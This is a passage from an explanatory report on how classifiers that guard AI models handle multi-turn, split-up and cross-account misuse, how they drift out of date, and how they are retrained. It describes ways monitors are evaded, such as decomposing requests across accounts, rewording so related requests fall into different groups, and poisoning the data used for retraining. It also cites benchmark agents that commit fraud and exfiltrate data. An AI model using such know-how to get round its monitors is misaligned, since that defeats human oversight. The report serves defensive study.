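With Llama, scoring single messages worked best overall. In conversations with seven or more user messages, scoring one or two messages at a time gave an AUC of about 0.86, while scoring all the messages together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, as each harmless message pulls the combined direction away from the unsafe one. The order was reversed with Qwen, but every setting was close to guessing, so the Llama result may be specific to that model.

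The choice of harmless conversations mattered more than the number of messages. Against short, polished chats written by a language model, the three-message version had an AUC of 0.98 instead of 0.76. The threshold chosen on these synthetic chats wrongly flagged 8.7% of them, but it flagged 90.9% of the real chats. Sheta and colleagues left some real chats containing jailbreak templates in the harmless set, so a few of these flags may be correct.

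Their detector never reads the replies, which helps explain its worst result. On 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually, its AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for three at a time. The user messages in these conversations looked more innocent than ordinary chat because the harmful content appeared in the replies. A filter for the bank would likewise need the assistant's earlier answers to identify which fund "that one" refers to.

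### Catching a violation in time

A correct verdict on a finished conversation may come too late to prevent harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi therefore score monitors on when they raise the alarm in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, most of them completed by a language model that also simulated the agents' tools. For each harmful record, they mark a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor has no basis for raising the alarm at message 1, and by message 71 it is too late to stop the agent from sending the data.

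The monitors that judged the agent's actions separated split-up harmful tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at raising the first alarm inside the window, which typically covered ten messages. For the bank, the useful time to raise an alarm is just before the assistant sends the answer that completes the recommendation. Blocking the customer's first question about funds would prevent the recommendation, but would also block many people who only wanted a list.

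### Frozen weights or one message at a time

Suppose 1,000 customers end their conversations with "And how much would that be?", and in 300 of those conversations the answer would complete a recommendation. A filter that receives only this sentence has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it will be wrong at least 300 times. Daily retraining can't change that, because the earlier messages are missing from the filter's input. In this case, the term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound stays large however well the operator trains the filter.

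Language models can fail in the same way. Ma and colleagues tested two defences that prompt a model to check for danger, both designed for single prompts. When they applied these defences to each turn separately, 63.5% and 86.2% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded.

The same problem appears with images. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, studied picture stories in which every panel looks harmless but the sequence insults a group of people. Dedicated safety models caught at most 34.9% of them. A monitor that read all the prompts so far caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless stories with nearly the same prompts. The monitor read prompts while the safety models examined finished pictures, so the monitor's access to earlier prompts may not explain the whole difference.

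The filters that did well in these tests also had frozen weights, so freezing isn't what makes a filter miss earlier messages. A filter misses them when the operator doesn't send them to it. F5's complaint about prompt chaining therefore applies to any filter that checks each message separately, but not to classifiers in general.

A classifier needs the conversation history to catch these violations, but the history alone is not enough. Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard read the same three-message conversations, and Qwen3Guard, the smaller model, apparently did far better, probably because of differences in training. Frozen weights do preserve gaps in training, as CRA-Net's failures on patterns absent from its training show, but classifiers have the same weakness with unfamiliar single prompts.

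### Requests split across sessions and accounts

A filter that checks an entire transcript still checks only one chat at a time. The bank's customer could ask two of the four questions on Monday and the other two in a new chat on Thursday. The bank can connect the chats if the customer logs in, but it then has to decide which old messages to keep.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two ways of detecting misuse spread over several prompts. One checks a user's most recent prompts, which works well when most of them are harmful but poorly when the user mixes in many harmless ones. The other keeps up to 30 of the prompts that a guard model scored as most suspicious, from a history of up to 400. Harmless prompts can't push these out, and detection improved. The second method still requires each part of the harmful task to look at least slightly suspicious,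 and the provider to know that all the prompts came from one person.

Someone with several accounts can avoid this kind of record. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers with thirty targets split their operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does something similar as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model examines the related requests together. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because it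 compares each one with a summary of every group instead of every past conversation.

They tested the new monitor on computer security tasks divided among accounts and hidden in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks at false positive rates of about 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.5%, and the ordinary one caught 55%. To catch 85% in the heavier traffic, the new monitor needed a false positive rate of 4.3%. In a large service, where attacks are likely to be much rarer than one in 100, these rates would produce many false alarms for each attack caught. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, even if the attacker had already obtained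 something useful.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to evade it. They could delay detection by changing vocabulary so that related requests fell into different groups, and Brown and colleagues revised the system in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. A filter that evaluates each attempt separately can't use that repetition as evidence.

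*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on all such monitors. Three accounts that each ask for one piece of a harmful task might belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who each need one piece for ordinary work. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them will behave the same way in both, so it can stop the attacker only by also blocking the strangers. A more capable model doesn't help, because the service can't observe whether one person receives all three answers.

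Whether this limit makes defence impractical depends on how honest users behave. If they ask for these pieces from long-standing accounts while attackers use new ones, the service can restrict new accounts with little effect on honest users. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the two groups look alike. If the service then blocks 1% of requests for each piece, regardless of who sends them, a task with four pieces, the average in Sun and colleagues' experiments, would still get through at least 96% of the time. An attacker who can retry blocked pieces would succeed more often.

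Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They required each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

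Sun and colleagues' test is harder than Brown and colleagues', whose harmless traffic consisted of general coding and web conversations. Brown and colleagues' monitor works when the pieces of an attack resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues removed that advantage by including harmless requests for exactly the same pieces. It is unknown how often real attacks consist of pieces that harmless users also request.

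Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs more than a better reading of the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, a barrier to opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. A bank can already link accounts reliably because customers prove who they are before they can log in. A public chatbot that accepts any email address would have to ask for more identification to do the same, which would reduce users' privacy and disadvantage people who can't provide it.

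## How filters go out of date and how long updates take

Even if the bank sends its filter whole conversations and knows who each customer is, the filter will get worse if it isn't updated as customers' prompts change. Researchers call this change drift, or distribution shift that builds up over time. Of all the weaknesses of static classifiers, this one follows most directly from freezing the weights. The harm depends on how fast prompts change and how soon the operator can release a filter trained on the new ones.

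Measuring drift requires prompts with dates, but most security datasets have no usable dates. If researchers shuffle a year's prompts and test on a random tenth, an attack that first appeared in June will be in both the training and test data, and the filter will seem to handle new attacks well. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a random split and a split by date measure different things, and that only the split by date shows how well a classifier will work after release.

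### Nine months without retraining

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model as a detector on the first month's prompts and didn't update it after that. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

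Retraining removed nearly all of this decline. Over the whole period, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week with a correct label for every new prompt caught 99.7%. The size of the decline is uncertain because the 95.8% has a margin of error of two percentage points and the researchers ran their test on the final month only once.

How well a detector ages also depends on the underlying model. TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks when frozen after the same month of training, compared with 98.0% for the larger model (both at a false positive rate of 1%). With weekly retraining on correct labels, TinyLlama reached 99.7% and the larger model 99.8%. The smaller model learned the new attacks almost as well once it had examples, but it was worse at recognising them without examples.

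The dataset only partly reflects what real attackers did. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 templates from archived copies of the site and used the votes to estimate how often people would have used each one. They simulated two kinds of user, one who picks popular templates and one who picks those gaining votes fastest. Each template appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request attached each time. Much of the drift comes from one template replacing another in popularity, and a detector that retrains weekly has many chances to learn a template while it is in use.

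Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn attacks, automated attacks and jailbreaks written for a single request, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who revised a prompt after each block would probably cause faster drift, as the spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' game. The dataset also keeps the correct label for each prompt fixed, so it cannot show what happens when an operator changes its policy.

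### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand would cost too much for most operators. In a test by Piet and colleagues, people labelled only the first month of prompts. The detector then labelled each week's prompts itself and was retrained on everything collected so far. This worked as well as retraining with correct labels, with a detection rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

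A filter can learn from its own verdicts if prompts change gradually. Suppose the bank's filter gives a slightly unusual request for advice a score of 0.80, above its threshold of 0.70. The filter correctly labels the request a violation, and after retraining it gives similar wording 0.95. A still more unusual request that would have scored 0.60 before might now score 0.80, so the filter labels that one correctly too. But if customers' wording changes all at once and the new requests score 0.40, the filter wrongly labels them permitted. Retraining on those labels then lowers the scores of similar requests even further.

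Self-labelling did much worse when Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human-labelled data. The detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the table compares detection rates at 0.3% instead.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Frozen detector | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
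| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Self-labelling did not help detectors that started with one week of data and retrained every two months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it made detection worse. Detectors that started with one week of data caught between 96.3% and 97.5% of jailbreaks after self-labelling, compared with 98.0% when they were not updated. Infrequent retraining was a problem only for detectors that started with little data. A detector that started with a full month of labelled data did as well in the final month with monthly retraining as with weekly retraining.

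Attempts to reduce the resources self-labelling needs also made it less accurate. Retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the frozen detector. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, though a person labelling prompts might sensibly start with them. TinyLlama gained only about one percentage point from its own labels, compared with six from correct ones.

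The self-trained detector did worst on entirely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated methods absent from their dataset. Of the attacks that obtained a harmful reply, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. If it had then labeled these prompts for its next round of training, it would have marked most of them as harmless. An operator therefore needs another way to notice new attacks, and a way to teach the filter about them.

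### Inside one update

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commercial filter goes out of date and how long it takes to update. Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells the filter, a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Until spring 2026, its staff updated the model by hand. Security specialists found an attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and released the model. A full cycle took between a few days and a couple of weeks. Labelling and training alone took 40 to 90 hours per threat, because the retrained model often failed its tests and staff had to repeat the work.

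Since April 2026, Sangfor has used an automated system called SESG (self-evolving safety guardrails) for most updates. An update begins when staff confirm that the filter is missing a threat. They describe the threat, including what does and doesn't count as an instance of it, and attach at least 30 examples.

Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new way of disguising requests, the software applies it to requests that staff have already labelled. The old labels still apply, since a disguise doesn't change whether a request is harmful. If the threat is a new kind of harm, the models write examples on that subject. For gambling, for example, the harmful examples help people gamble, and the harmless ones discuss the same games but discourage gambling.

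The software next checks the labels and chooses which examples to keep. It runs each example through the current filter eight times and keeps those that the filter gets wrong at least once or judges with an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It also keeps some easy examples, with proportionally more from the category (harmful or harmless) that the filter already handles well. In total, it keeps between 50% and 70% of the new examples.

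| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and describe it | About 2 hours |
| Language models write examples | About 5 hours |
| Software checks and selects examples | About 3 hours |
| Training | About 6 hours |
| Corrective training, if the tests require it | About 8 hours |

The total is 16 hours, or 24 with corrective training, which two of the six updates described in detail needed.

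Before release, the new filter has to pass tests on the new threat and on earlier ones. The software approves the filter if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the filter scores below 90 on the new threat, the software writes new examples and starts again. A filter with results in between gets corrective training, and staff take over after two failures.

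The 5-point limit applies to each update separately, so a filter could lose 5 points on an old threat at every update and still pass. That didn't happen over the six updates. The score for the first threat Sangfor added was 96.7 just after the filter learned it and 96.2 five updates later. Between the original filter and the last version, scores rose on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

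The updates corrected false alarms as well as misses. The original filter caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling. For role-play, it caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the updates, it caught 98.9% of the gambling requests and 97.7% of the harmful role-play requests, with false positive rates below 2% for both. Sangfor's staff helped build these tests from the company's own traffic. On three other test sets, which the researchers recreated from published attacks, the last version scored between 92.4 and 97.1.

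### A few examples are enough for known strategies

Sangfor's system depends on turning a few dozen examples into thousands. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this could work with even fewer examples. The researchers gave each defence one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, each applying the same approach to a different harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variations and on harmless prompts.

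New attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over three protected models. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy, like those an attacker might write after being blocked, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the single examples, and about 1.3% when they added the full set of variations.

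Another method, which requires no retraining, was to have a language model write text patterns that match the attack. With one example per strategy, the patterns also cut the success rate of attacks in the same style more than fifteenfold, but they worked much less well on altered versions. Operators could use them as a stopgap while training a better update.

Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals of harmless prompts after fine-tuning. The filter was trained on harmless prompts from WildChat, and the refusal test also used WildChat, so the rise might be larger on other traffic. The experiment also started after the attack had been found, and it measured how many examples a filter needs but not how long the whole process takes.

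Companies report that the whole update process takes longer than training alone. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but if an attack exposes a fundamental weakness, fixing it may take weeks or months.

### Backlog and exposure

The time a single update takes matters less if threats arrive faster than staff can handle them. Working by hand, Sangfor's staff could deal with three or four threats a month. In about two months between April and June 2026, 15 threats required an update. At the manual pace, staff would have finished six to eight of them and left seven to nine waiting.

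If a threats arrive each month and staff can handle c of them, then after t months

backlog = (a − c)t

waiting time for a new threat = (a − c)t / c

With a = 7.5 and c = 3.5, the backlog would be eight threats after two months, and a new threat would wait about 2.3 months before anyone started on it. After a year, the backlog would be 48 threats and the wait nearly 14 months. The automated system could complete 15 updates one after another in at most 15 days, with about 30 hours of staff work. It completed 14 of them without further help.

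The calculation probably overstates the danger, because staff would handle serious threats first and could combine similar ones. Sangfor may also have counted more threats because it was monitoring more closely.

For a single attack, the operator's exposure is roughly the number of times people use it each day multiplied by the retraining lag in days. Retraining lag is the time from the first use of an attack that the filter misses to the release of a version that catches it. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are only part of this lag, since the clock starts when staff begin to confirm the threat and stops before the final release review. Suppose people use an attack 200 times a day, nobody notices it for ten days, and release checks take a day:

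| Case | Days unnoticed | Days waiting | Days updating | Days in release checks | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no backlog | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2,800 |
| By hand, after two months of backlog | 10 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 16,800 |
| Automated | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Automated, noticed in two days | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 800 |

Automating the update avoids the backlog, but if there was no backlog to begin with, it reduces exposure by only a seventh. Noticing the attack eight days sooner reduces the remaining exposure by two-thirds. If the attack cost £2,000 to find, as in the earlier example, the cost per use rises from about 70p in the first case to £2.50 in the last.

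Use of an attack usually grows as people share it, so it does more harm on later days than on early ones. If people use an attack ten times on the first day and its use doubles each day, they will have used it 150 times after four days and 2,550 times after eight.

The same number of uses can also do very different amounts of damage. Peng and colleagues consider fast updates a poor defence where one harmful reply can cause serious harm, and a better one where misuse takes many exchanges. Anthropic relies on this difference in its report, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an update after ten days could interrupt the project. At the bank, one reply can complete a prohibited recommendation, so every use during the lag can be a complete violation.

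### New forms and new content

How soon an operator notices a gap depends on what is new about the prompts. Ming and colleagues distinguish between attacks that are new in form, which make a familiar request in an unfamiliar way, such as in classical Chinese or mathematical notation, and harms that are new in content, which appear in ordinary language but concern a subject the filter never learned about. At the bank, a poem asking for investment advice would be new in form. A plainly worded request for help hiding income from the tax office would be new in content if the filter had been trained only on investment advice.

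Anomaly detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data, suit attacks with a new form. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues use one to decide when a filter should retrain. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service assistant had begun to use a language model. Their filter has 137 million parameters and trained on short, plain English prompts. It computes a list of values f for each new prompt and measures the distance

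d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

from the average μ of the safe training prompts, and again from the average of the unsafe ones. Σ records how much the values normally vary and how they vary together, so a difference counts for more when it is rare among the training prompts. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds that of 99% of training prompts, the software treats the new prompt as an anomaly and retrains the filter on it.

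Yang and colleagues tested a detector on ten kinds of jailbreak. It flagged 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. They then updated the detector one prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two prompts, compared with four for Llama Guard, though some kinds of attack took up to 38.

The filter learned an attack from two prompts, which suggests that it had learned to recognise a format. All ten jailbreaks changed the form of the request, for example by encoding it or placing it inside computer code. The updates used only attack prompts, so the filter may have learned to block every prompt in those formats, as an early version of HaloGuard did with Chinese script. Yang and colleagues checked for false alarms only on plain English prompts, so their test would not reveal this.

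Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. On two of the three that were new in content, misinformation about national territory and misinformation that could cause physical harm, its anomaly detector flagged nothing, so the filter never retrained. Its F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.8, compared with 99.1 for Sangfor's last version. A false sentence about which country owns an island looks much like any other sentence about geography, with no unusual spelling or format. The detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples for each of the other four threats, including gambling requests, the third threat with new content.

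Sangfor uses a different measure that compares meaning. A separate model converts each conversation into a list of values that represents its subject, and the software calculates

s(x) = average of (1 − cos(x, x′)) over the ten most similar training examples x′

where cos is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. If the filter has never trained on anything about gambling, a question about betting systems gets a high score even in plain language. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups them by subject. At least 30 must fall into one group before staff review it. This avoids many false alarms, but if a bank's customers sent five such requests a day, the group would take six days to fill.

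This measure can also miss new harms. Suppose the bank's filter trained on thousands of permitted questions about pensions, and customers started asking for a prohibited kind of pension advice. The new questions would be close in meaning to the old ones, so they would get low scores. Sangfor still learns about new harms mainly from its customers. In one case, a bank reported that the filter had let through requests for help with gambling.

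### Noticing attacks in other ways

An operator can also judge a prompt by its effect on the model instead of its wording. When the protected model gives a harmful reply, a monitor built by Piet and colleagues uses a language model to separate the prompt into the harmful request and the text around it. The monitor then combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

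This monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks in the main dataset at a false positive rate of 1%, which is worse than the self-trained detector. But on the two attack methods that were new to both, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor needs no retraining for new attacks, because a jailbreak has the same effect however it is written. It is too slow to run before every reply, and it depends on another filter to recognise harmful replies. Most general filters would not count an investment recommendation as harmful, so the bank would have to supply its own check on replies.

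Other methods watch a series of prompts for signs that attackers have switched methods. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each attack prompt with stored examples from every known method. For each known method, they calculate

p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of stored examples and m is how many of them are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. A small p is evidence that the prompt came from elsewhere. Their detector averages this evidence over the latest ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method fits for three steps in a row.

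The detector identified 45.8% of new methods. A version that accumulated evidence over the entire series identified 64.8%, but old prompts could affect its verdicts long after attackers had changed methods. Both versions need a series that contains only attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and the attacks that a filter misses are the hardest to separate.

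People find many attacks without any of these tools. Anthropic runs slower, more capable classifiers over past conversations, pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets, and offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work on a wide range of requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives outside testers a single place to report them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes software that regularly searches new research papers for jailbreaks. This search can find an attack before anyone uses it on a given service, but only if the attack's inventor has published it.

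### What slows an update

Training a filter only on examples of a new attack can make it forget what it learned from older examples. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating their filter. Adjusting every weight brought detection of the new attacks to 100%, but the F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80%. When they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, detection averaged 99% and the F1 score was 85%.

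They also updated one filter on all ten kinds of attack in sequence, and it caught every test attack of each kind. However, they tested each kind right after the filter learned it, so the result shows that the filter could keep learning, but not that the final version still caught the kinds it learned first.

Sangfor avoids forgetting by starting from the original language model each time and retraining it on the examples kept from every update. If an update goes wrong, staff can return to the previous version. Each threat adds only 2,000 to 2,800 examples to the training data, because the software discards the rest. Piet and colleagues kept every prompt, and they expect the cost of retraining to become a problem over several years. The specialist models that Mo and colleagues propose would avoid most of this cost.

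Some operators have too few examples to retrain a filter. *LiSA* (2026) is meant for services where failures are rare and the operator hears of them only through occasional user reports. It leaves the filter's weights frozen and organises the reports into guidance that the filter can apply to later cases.

New false positives are another reason to delay a release. An update that teaches a filter to catch one more kind of violation can also make it block permitted prompts that resemble the violation. When Ming and colleagues trained a version only on examples that were hard for the previous filter, it wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless prompts about gambling, compared with 1.5% for a version also trained on some easy examples.

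Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a stricter release rule than Sangfor's in *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, SecWest's summary of a conference talk from October 2026. A new filter goes into use only if it still catches as many attacks as before and its false positive rate stays within a set limit. Sangfor's rule has no separate limit on false positives, since the F1 score combines them with misses. Bolloju's system uses AI agents to invent attacks and find the filter's mistakes before real attackers do. This causes a different delay, because the agents report so many apparent failures that sorting the real ones from the false ones becomes a separate task.

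Attackers can also tamper with the examples a filter learns from. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that when tampered samples made up about 1% of a Rapid Response system's training data, the updated filter could block up to 100% of a targeted group of harmless prompts or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks.

Partly for this reason, Sangfor still requires staff to confirm each threat before an update begins. This takes two hours, a small part of the total, but an attack that arrives on a Friday night may wait until Monday for review. Self-labelling removes both the wait and the human check. Staff also have to take over when the automated system can't learn a threat. SESG failed to complete only one update, for an attack in a rare language, because the models that generate its training examples perform poorly in such languages.

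## Turning a written policy into fixed labels

Before an operator can train or retrain a filter, someone has to decide which examples break the policy. F5 argues that turning complex business or legal policies into fixed labels is often impractical. Staff write guidelines for applying the policy, annotators use them to label each example, and training on those labels sets the boundary between prompts that pass and prompts that don't. Information is lost at each step, so the filter learns from an incomplete version of the policy.

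### The bank's rule in UK regulation

The bank's ban on recommending investments to individual customers follows the distinction in UK regulation between giving information and giving a personal recommendation. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has been reviewing what counts as each. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* describes a new service called targeted support, in which a firm makes suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics. For example, a firm could suggest that a customer with excess cash invest it in an ISA, a tax-free account. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) contains final rules to make narrower advice easier to offer. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) explains that this "limited scope advice" is a personal recommendation on one decision, without a full review of the customer's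 finances.

The customer with £40,000 might therefore get several kinds of answer:

| Kind of help | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General information | "An equity fund holds shares in many companies." | Available |
| Targeted support | "We suggest that customers with a lot of spare cash consider an ISA." | Available since April 2026 from firms with permission, of which there are 19 |
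| Limited scope advice | "You should put your £40,000 in the global equity fund." | Available from authorised advisers, with simpler rules from 2 June 2027 |
| Full advice | A plan for the customer's pension, debts and savings | Available from authorised advisers |

The wording doesn't always show which kind of help a customer is getting. "We suggest an ISA" is targeted support if the bank suggests one to everyone in a group, and a personal recommendation if the bank chose it after considering this customer's own situation.

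Firms have struggled before to distinguish investment advice from other services. Professional Adviser's *FCA tweaks guidance on what constitutes 'advice'* reports that the FCA issued earlier guidance after confusion among advisory firms, partly because it feared that uncertainty was discouraging low-cost online services. According to Professional Adviser's *The FCA's five key tests for investment advice*, a service counted as investment advice if it met all five tests in the draft guidance. Actuarial Post's *FCA to help people with simplified advice plans* notes that in March 2026 the FCA still had to update its guidance on which services need permission.

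### Questions a written rule leaves open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why no wording settles every case in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. He attributed it partly to the vagueness of ordinary words and partly to rule-makers, who can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy, so someone has to make that choice when a child arrives with one.

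A case can be doubtful even when a rule's wording plainly covers it. In a 2008 article in the *New York University Law Review*, Schauer recounts an objection from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who asked about a group that wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but a vehicle ban meant to keep the park quiet has little to do with memorials.

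The bank's rule has similar gaps. The people who wrote it may never have considered a reply such as "Most of our customers in their late fifties choose the balanced fund." A static classifier will still score that reply by its resemblance to training examples, not by anyone's decision about such cases. Hart criticised lawyers for deliberately doing something similar when they freeze a rule's meaning by picking out features of the obvious cases and applying the rule to anything that has them. This makes verdicts predictable, but it settles future cases before anyone knows what they involve.

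Some policies leave these decisions until later by design. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for situations that come up often. If writing a detailed rule took 400 hours and saved five minutes on each case, the time saved would equal the time spent after 4,800 cases. A service that screens a million prompts a day reaches that number in about seven minutes, which is a strong reason to settle as much as possible in advance.

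Kaplow treats complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards, and F5 mixes the two when it complains about "complex" policies. Annotators can turn a rule with forty conditions into labels if they can check each condition. A short instruction to act in the customer's interests is harder to translate, because its content depends on judgments nobody has made yet. The FCA's rules include such standards. Wraight reports that advice must be suitable, clearly explained and in customers' interests, and that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints, will continue to investigate them individually. The bank's annotators would have to predict the ombudsman's decisions.

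### How far annotators agree

Annotation guidelines replace some of this judgment with instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to labeling text. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the reading of a rule that the guidelines spell out. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and their disagreements are part of the data. The bank needs prescriptive labels to enforce its policy, while descriptive labels would suit a survey of which replies customers regard as advice. If the bank didn't choose between them, its labels would neither apply one rule consistently nor measure opinion reliably.

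To test the effect of instructions, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, another received a short definition of hate speech, and the third received detailed guidelines. The final column below is calculated from the study's agreement figures.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Best accuracy a filter could achieve |
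|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 74–85% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 73–84% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 94–97% |

Fleiss' kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Chance would have produced about 67% agreement in the first two groups, so their results are poor. A short definition worked no better than asking for opinions. The experiment covers only one subject and one set of guidelines, but the gap is large.

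Disagreement limits the accuracy that a test can show. If a share q of annotators would call a post hateful, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A filter tested against one annotator's label does best by giving the majority's answer, which is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. At q = 0.8, two annotators agree 68% of the time and the best filter is right 80% of the time. Across many posts with average agreement A, the best possible accuracy lies between

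A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

It equals A if every post is either unanimous or evenly split, and reaches the upper limit if all posts are equally divisive.

Taking the majority of three annotators makes the labels steadier. At q = 0.8, the best filter would match 90% of the majority labels instead of 80% of the individual ones. But a majority label hides disagreement. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a reason to act, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Clearer guidelines help but never cover everything. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues cite.

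High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If the bank's guidelines misstate the FCA's rules, its annotators could agree on every example and the filter could score 100% while enforcing the wrong policy.

Wrong labels can also make a good filter look bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed the prompts labeled harmful that its guard seemed to miss on public benchmarks, and judged that most were harmless. The guard's own developers did this review, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Reviewing only the guard's apparent failures also can't reveal cases where the guard and the benchmark made the same mistake.

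### What training leaves out

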